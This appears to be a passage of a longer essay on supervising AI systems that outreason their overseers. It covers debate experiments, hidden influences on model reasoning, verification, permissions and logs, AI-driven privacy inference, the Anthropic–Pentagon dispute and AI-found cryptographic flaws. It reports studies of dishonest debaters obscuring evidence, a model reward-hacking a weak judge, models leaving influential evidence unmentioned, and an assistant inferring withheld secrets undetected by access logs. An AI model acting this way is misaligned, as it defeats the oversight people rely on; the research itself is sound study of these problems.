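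A single adviser can leave out passages that weaken its case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan and colleagues' tests, more persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

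Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, and that future AIs may also reason better than their supervisors.

### When the judge has the facts but lacks the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying ability acted as judges.

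When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. Every judge, including the weakest, was more accurate with the article than with debate. A supervisor who lacks information therefore does best to get the documents, and debate is a substitute when they are too long to read or the supervisor isn't allowed to see them.

When no information was hidden from the judges, debate helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap to close.

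Kenton and colleagues then read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In those cases the judge already had the argument it needed, so more documents would not have helped.

The questions with nothing hidden don't perfectly isolate reasoning. A judge may get a chemistry question wrong because it never learned a particular fact, and a debater who states that fact has no article to quote in support.

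In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates of this kind. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not change it significantly.

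This is a clear gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy was 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiment and 94% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judges had verified quotations. The questions and participants differed too, so the quotations may explain only part of the gap. Style can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points by changing how one side argued, without changing the underlying evidence.

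### Judging answers one couldn't have found

A judge can sometimes supervise reasoning far beyond its own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed the judge a whole problem and one AI's proposed answer. The AI defended its answer, either alone or in a debate with a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

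The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the answer itself, first for the judge without a critic and then for the judge with one.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solved alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself |
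|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points from hearing the critic. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few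 to establish a general rule.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A critic can point to a particular input on which a program fails, and the judge then only has to check that case. Debate can therefore narrow a gap in reasoning ability when the flaw is simple enough for the judge to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In the 2024 logic puzzles, the judge could not confirm flaws even after they were pointed out.

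In the "obfuscated arguments problem", a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims so difficult that neither debater can tell which is false, even though both know that one must be. To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of identifying the false one. The debater making the argument then loses unless it can show that one of the probabilities is wrong in a particular direction.

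This method also rejects some sound arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it has only about a 37% chance. An honest opponent who can't tell whether the steps are 99% or 99.9% reliable has good reason to doubt the conclusion, even when every step is correct. A superior reasoner's advantage over its supervisor may lie precisely in producing long, delicate arguments of this kind.

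### Asking the AI to show its sources

Since quotations helped judges so much, a natural remedy is to make an AI show its sources. That works only if the sources it shows are the ones that influenced its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using a small forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time from the prompt and had the model answer three times. They compared its forecasts and written reasoning with those it gave with all the articles.

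Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so someone comparing the explanations could not have told that the article mattered.

The true share could be lower, because with only three runs, some shifts of just over 5 points may be chance, and in those cases the reasoning had no real influence to reveal. The share could also be higher, because the researchers measured change by comparing words and strings of characters, so a reworded explanation counted as changed even if neither version mentioned the article.

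The model was more open about false evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article per question, the model followed the article and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%. A supervisor could have caught many of these errors by checking the cited article. But the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, so its forecast could be unsound even when it cited its source honestly.

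Written reasoning may also add little to a forecast the model has already settled on. When a larger version of the model had to answer without written reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions. Letting it reason first raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

A supervisor who controls what the model reads can run the removal test instead of relying on the model's explanation. Like other ablations, the test can miss evidence that appears in more than one article. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. When they changed the evidence, this estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the written reasoning had not changed.

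These methods can show which evidence affected an answer, but not whether the AI drew the right conclusion from it. Even if an AI that reasons better than its supervisor lists every source accurately, the supervisor may not be able to follow how it got from the sources to the answer.

### Conclusions that can be checked

Some conclusions are hard to reach but easy to check. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

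Mathematicians can get the same benefit for a long proof by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This takes no mathematical insight, so the program can verify a proof from an AI that is better at mathematics than any person. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, since the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

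Software tests have a similar weakness. While running debates about programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that the automatic tests for some tasks didn't match the written instructions. A program could fail the tests despite following the instructions, or pass without following them.

Reliable checks also help in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. A critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer.

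The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when a program checked its answers against known solutions. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the reliable check. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length.

### How long a track record?

No program can check a forecast when it is made. The supervisor can only see how the forecaster's predictions turn out, and small differences in skill take a long time to show.

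Suppose an AI's true average Brier score is 0.01 better than a rival's, roughly what search added in Bridgewater's main test. To compare them, a supervisor gives both the same questions and subtracts one squared error from the other on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, an illustrative figure, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,760

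The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take only about 440 questions, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed by three-quarters. With 38 questions, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 2025 comparison, a difference would have to be at least about 0.07 to have an 80% chance of being detected under the same assumptions.

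The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about related events, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises to about 3,350. At 500 questions a year, even the original 1,760 would take three and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

A long record is also weak evidence of how well an AI predicts rare events. An AI may forecast hundreds of ordinary elections well and still misjudge the risk of a nuclear war. Other conclusions are never tested. If an AI advises against a merger and the company cancels it, nobody finds out whether the merger would have failed. The supervisor can ask for shorter-term predictions based on the same reasoning, such as whether the other company will lose its largest customer this year, but a correct prediction supports only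 part of the argument.

### Permissions, logs and guesswork

Companies normally control what an AI can learn through permissions, which limit the files it may open, and access logs, which record the files it did open. Both are well suited to overseeing an AI whose advantage comes from having more information. A supervisor can deny the AI a sensitive file, or check the log for files the AI read but left out of its explanation. But the log shows only that the AI opened a file, and the supervisor needs something like the removal test to find out whether the file affected the answer.

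Permissions also can't limit what an AI concludes from the files it is allowed to read. Suppose a company keeps its plan to close a factory in a file that its AI assistant can't open. The assistant can still see that the factory has no maintenance budget after June, that nobody has renewed its lease and that managers have stopped hiring there. If 1 factory in 20 closes in a typical year and each clue is four times as likely when a closure is planned, three independent clues raise the probability of a closure from 5% to 77%. The assistant may have needed every file it opened for its work, so nothing in the access log would look wrong.

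A capable reasoner may therefore be able to guess much of what a company withholds. Sarfati and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well a small model can do this. The model gave the correct answer 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned it, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not, even though it had no list of options to choose from.

These figures also show that withholding information works fairly well, since accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower without the answer in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because questions whose answers don't appear in the news may be harder anyway, and the model may have remembered some answers from training. A stronger model would probably guess more of the withheld answers, depending on how many clues they had left elsewhere. Better reasoning could reveal a planned factory closure from its effects on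 budgets and hiring, but not a randomly generated password, which leaves no clues in other records.

A company could remove the clues by restricting the assistant's access to more files, but the assistant needs many of them for ordinary work, and people rarely know in advance which combination will reveal a secret. An AI can also pass on more than its supervisor intended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that accurate statements can lead a debate to the correct verdict without controlling what else the transcript conveys.

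Permissions can restrict what the assistant does as well as what it reads. If it can't send messages outside the company or place orders without a manager's approval, it can do less harm with a correct guess about the factory. This protection doesn't depend on how the assistant reached its conclusion, but the manager still has to judge whether each action is sensible.

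## Privacy: collecting personal data and inferring it

The company that hid its plan to close a factory couldn't stop its AI assistant from working the plan out from budgets and hiring records. People have the same difficulty keeping secrets about themselves. A shop that wants to know which of its customers are pregnant can get access to that information by buying records from a fertility app, or it can infer that a customer is pregnant when she starts buying unscented lotion and vitamins and stops buying wine.

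A shopper loses the same secret whether a shop buys her fertility records or infers it from its own sales records. A ban on selling fertility records would stop only the first, because the shop would still have its sales records, which it needs to restock shelves and handle returns. A bought record may be out of date, but it usually describes something she did, whereas an inference can be wrong from the start, for example if she is shopping for her sister.

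### Governments as customers

Data brokers gather personal information from phone apps, websites and cars and sell it to customers that include US intelligence agencies. According to *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then-director Avril Haines asked a panel of advisers how the agencies should handle such data. ODNI released a partly declassified version of the panel's report in June 2023, after the privacy group EPIC requested it.

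The agencies were buying more and more data, including people's locations. EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) says the panel found that the agencies didn't know how much data they had bought, what types they held or what they were doing with it. The Washington Times (2023) quotes the panel's warning that the data cover "nearly everyone". Much of it was so sensitive that the government could once have obtained it only by investigating a particular person, if at all.

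Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports of the US military buying commercial data. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

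In May 2024, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data that seem harmless on their own can raise serious privacy concerns once agencies combine and analyse them. A new framework that year called for stricter handling of "sensitive" purchased data, but Just Security objects that the framework doesn't even name location data as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying details or reveals their "pattern of life".

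The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's safeguards for AI in national security. The replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a framework due in September.

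### What strangers can work out

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer facts such as home city, age or income from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The first guess from GPT-4, the best model tested, agreed with human labellers about 85% of the time. The labellers had also inferred these facts, with some help from search engines, so the study mainly showed that a model could cheaply do what a patient reader could do. Removing obvious personal details from the posts gave little protection.

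It takes surprisingly few facts to identify someone, although a city, an age and a job aren't always enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans. Another study found that four records of a phone's location and time single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. Removing names from bought location data therefore does little to hide the people in it.

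Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could name the people behind online accounts. For ethical reasons, they mostly used people who had already linked their accounts to their real names, and hid the names and links from the agents. The agents correctly identified 226 (67%) of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to name anyone in the rest, so 90% of the names they gave were right. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, they identified between 25% and 52%, and 72% to 90% of the names they gave were right.

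The researchers also tested the AI on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published for research. The AI named 11 people. Nine of the names seemed correct, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't fully confirm them.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the experiments together cost less than $2,000. At those prices, one correct identification of a Hacker News user cost roughly $1.50 to $6. During the Vietnam War, according to Just Security, a US Army programme that monitored protesters and civil rights groups used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Running an AI on 100,000 online profiles would cost $100,000 to $400,000. (The army's files contained more than names, so this compares only the scale of the effort.)

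The success rate would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the AI to make wrong guesses about as rarely as in their tests. Even so, a larger share of the names it gives could be wrong if fewer of the people can be found. Everyone in the Hacker News test had a public profile under their real name. If only 1 account in 10 belonged to someone who could be found, and the AI still named the wrong person for about 7% of accounts, then out of 1,000 accounts it would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly.

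Another of their experiments shows more clearly how much reasoning contributes. The researchers tried to match 987 people's professional profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, an older statistical method found 0.1% of their accounts. A language-model system found 36.0%, or 45.1% when its model reasoned for longer. The evidence was the same, so the additional 9 points came from inference. With the threshold set for 90% accuracy, longer reasoning made no difference.

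More evidence also helps the AI identify people, so those who post less are still harder to find. In a test with film fans on Reddit, the AI matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would have found everything the AI did. People with anonymous accounts had been safe mainly because such an investigation took hours. Once the AI has found a name, other records about that person are easy to look up or buy, so a successful inference can lead to more data collection.

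### When lawful observations add up to a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Under the third-party doctrine, courts held for decades that people gave up this protection for records they shared with a business, such as the numbers they dialled or their bank transactions.

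In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Investigators had used a phone company's records to show that Timothy Carpenter was near a series of robberies. The Court ruled that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search, because they give a detailed picture of a person's life and living without a phone is hard.

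This reasoning resembles the "mosaic theory", which holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if each one is lawful. A federal appeals court had used the theory in 2010, in a case where police tracked a man's car for four weeks. The court said that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later reveals more. In securities law, the same metaphor has the opposite effect, because it lets analysts trade on what they piece together.

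The phone records in *Carpenter* showed only which area Carpenter was in, and some areas covered several square miles, so investigators had to infer that he was near the robberies. The Court rejected the argument that "inference insulates a search", but it left open whether obtaining less than seven days of records would also count as a search.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), police had made Google hand over location data for phones near a credit union around the time of a robbery. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining even a short stretch of such data is a search, since a single trip can reveal a person's politics, religion or medical problems.

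*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. For phone locations, courts no longer need to decide how many observations make a mosaic. They may still face that question with records such as shopping receipts, where no single item reveals much.

Both rulings concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over. Agencies argue that they need no warrant to buy similar records from a broker, because the government may buy what any private customer can buy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr agreed in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). Opponents can reply that the records reveal just as much whether an agency demands them or pays for them. *Chatrie* doesn't settle the dispute, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out.

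### The conclusion as personal data

European law comes closer to regulating what an organisation can infer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about things such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's husband, wife or partner counted as processing sensitive data, because any reader could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include such names. In 2024 the court also treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though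 customers might be buying for someone else.

If courts take this reasoning far enough, almost any record could become sensitive, including a receipt for unscented lotion. What a record reveals also depends on who reads it, just as the encrypted messages were worthless to an army that couldn't break the cipher. A company could collect data that seem harmless today, and next year a better model could use them to infer its customers' illnesses.

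Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in 2019 that European law gave people much weaker rights over inferences than over the data they had supplied. For example, the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data, so data protection law gave him no right to see it.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposed a right covering conclusions about people that are hard to verify and that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation. Before drawing such a conclusion, an organisation would have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for it and why it was relevant to the decision, and show that the data and methods were reliable. The person could challenge the conclusion afterwards. For example, a bank that marked down loan applicants for spelling mistakes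 would have to show that bad spellers repay less often and explain why spelling is an acceptable basis for judging applicants.

### Consent, collection and use

The pregnant customer agreed to let the shop record her purchases, and she had no reason to hide any one of them. Nobody told her what the whole list would reveal, and the shop may not have known until it studied the purchases of customers who had said they were pregnant. Those customers' consent helped to expose her, although she had not told the shop about her pregnancy. In the Lithuanian case, too, an official's declaration could reveal a partner's sexual orientation without the partner's agreement.

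Even consent to a single kind of record can mean little. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's location tracking. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Google had repeatedly prompted people to do so, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google didn't tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might obtain the records.

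Limits on collection help when an organisation has no good reason to keep a record. The results for film fans suggest that leaving less evidence protects people. But shops need to keep receipts, and people join online forums to read one another's posts. Rules strict enough to prevent every harmful inference would also stop many ordinary activities.

A limit on use would let a shop keep its receipts but forbid it from using them to infer which customers are pregnant. Similarly, a 2008 US law forbids employers from using genetic information in hiring decisions, even if they obtained it lawfully. That rule is easier to enforce than most because a rejected applicant knows about the decision and can challenge it.

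A customer may never learn that the shop has drawn a conclusion about her, so enforcing a limit on use would require a record of what staff asked the system, what it produced and what they did next. Someone outside the shop would need the power to inspect that record and punish violations. An access log wouldn't be enough, because staff open the sales files every day. The rule would also have to cover close substitutes for the restricted conclusion, because the shop could otherwise evade it by labelling the same customers "likely to buy a pram".

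### Wrong guesses

One objection to regulating inferences is that many are wrong and nobody can police what people conclude. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. If a shop's guesses about its customers are little better than chance, they reveal little private information.

But acting on a wrong inference about someone can harm them more than knowing the truth about them. Just Security gives the examples of a person being refused an immigration benefit or put on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Analysts may trust the system too much, and may fear being blamed more for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one. The person may also have no false record to correct, because every fact the system used could be true.

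Requiring inferences to be accurate, as Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest, would prevent some of these mistakes. But it would also give organisations a reason to collect more data, which is often the easiest way to make a prediction more accurate. Accuracy alone would not protect the pregnant customer if the shop is right about her, so their other requirement, that the inference be acceptable, is also needed.

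A better objection is that inferences are hard to police. A regulator can't tell what an official has concluded from reading someone's posts. But an official who wants to profile a million people needs a computer, which can record the instructions and results. Limits on how data is used are therefore more practical against mass profiling than against one official reading posts, provided that someone independent can check the records.

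### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over a limit on how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The main facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the department had been using a version of Claude made for national-security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

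In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the remaining two. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

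Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had fallen behind AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and do so on a huge scale.

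The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said no extra restriction was needed because law and Pentagon policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. The department also objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful government work. That is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon doesn't count buying data in bulk as mass surveillance. Both sides could therefore say they opposed mass surveillance and still disagree about letting Claude analyse the purchased records.

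That disagreement apparently helped end the talks. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing The New York Times, reports that Michael pressed for permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including locations and browsing histories. According to The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act but refused to allow analysis of bulk commercial data.

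EPIC's *Government AI is coming for your data* points out that material gathered under that act includes some Americans' communications. Anthropic therefore drew its line partly by where the data came from, not only by what Claude might infer about Americans.

Even if the department had accepted Anthropic's terms, Anthropic could not have checked whether the department followed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

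On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, though what this rules out depends on how the term is defined.

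The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that one of the two supply-chain designations was illegal, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

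On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

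On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining designation, but it wouldn't stop the department from buying Americans' data or analysing that data with another company's AI.

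## Broken cryptography: who gains power from data and from reasoning

Encryption keeps much private data away from governments and companies that would like to analyse it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

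### A secret in published mathematics

Most widely used encryption algorithms are public. Since the nineteenth century, designers have tried to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. Public-key encryption goes further and publishes one of its two keys. In one long-established scheme, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who found those primes could work out the private key. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody can find them in a reasonable time. Three months before the announcement, Pimpale (2026) called the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warned that AI might break them, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

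According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Rivals already had the published algorithms, so finding the weaknesses was an inference advantage. But the written results are now an information advantage, because a thief who copied them would not need to repeat the mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some US intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

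The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government networks, may already have known about the weakness. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. If it did, the companies have weakened a monopoly the public didn't know about. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery "new" and "valid". That suggests British codebreakers hadn't already made it, although an agency that had been using such a weakness would have good reason not to admit it.

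Anthropic had published smaller results of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack, because anyone with the code can run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was harder to check. Outsiders can't check the December findings at all, so they have to rely on the companies and the agencies.

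### Warnings and a reported pause

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first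 half of 2027.

VandeHei's account suggests that criminals who stole the mathematical findings may be unable to use them because they lack the computing power. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed such reports, saying it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

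The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports careful disclosure but says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause would therefore leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

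Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), summarising a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, says Anthropic made its finding in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. But both companies have some of the world's best models and a great deal of computing power, so their results don't show how soon a laboratory with much weaker models or much less computing power could do the same. A pause could still be useful if it delayed attackers while engineers replaced the vulnerable systems, though it might also delay the discovery of flaws in the replacements.

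### How data build on themselves

A company with exclusive data may keep its advantage much longer than a trader with private information. A trader's orders gradually reveal that information through the price, whereas a search engine can use its click records every day without showing them to anyone. In 2024, the court in the US antitrust case against Google found that 13 months of Google's search data equalled more than 17 years of data from Microsoft's Bing.

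In *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), the economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp treat data as a by-product of doing business. A company learns something about what customers want from each sale. It uses this data to make better predictions, which help it improve its product. The better product attracts more customers, whose purchases produce more data.

They measure a company's knowledge by Ω, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error of its predictions. Old data lose value as the world changes, so a simplified version of their equation is

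next Ω = 1 / (1/Ω + d) + n

where d measures how much the world changes between periods and n is the knowledge gained from new data. Suppose d is 0.1 and no new data arrive. A stock of 10 falls to 5 in one period, while a stock of 100 falls to about 9. The second company started with ten times as much knowledge but now has less than twice as much. To stay far ahead, it needs a constant flow of customers as well as a large archive.

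The feedback is strongest early on. A new company has little data because it has few customers, so its product is poor and attracts few more. It may have to sell at a loss for years to collect data. Later, more data bring smaller improvements, because prediction errors can't fall below zero. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data alone therefore can't keep an economy growing forever, although a leading company can remain ahead.

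Better inference can help small companies compete with large ones. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), by Farboodi, Mihet, Philippon and Veldkamp, finds that data tend to make large companies larger, but that a small company that is better at using data can overtake them if it can finance its early losses.

### How long a lead in reasoning lasts

An advantage in reasoning depends on computing power, skilled researchers and models that rivals can't use. It fades as researchers change jobs, companies build more data centres, and published results show others what is possible. Traders' advantages fade in a similar way as competitors adopt the same data and models.

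If the report about October and November is right, OpenAI took about a month to largely match Anthropic's finding. The companies say they are deliberately withholding exact discovery dates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models anyone could download were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is an average across benchmarks, and the gap may be larger for a rare skill such as finding flaws in cryptography.

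Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and developers of downloadable models match it three months after the release. People who rely on downloadable models are then nine months behind the company's staff, although the public comparison shows a gap of only three months.

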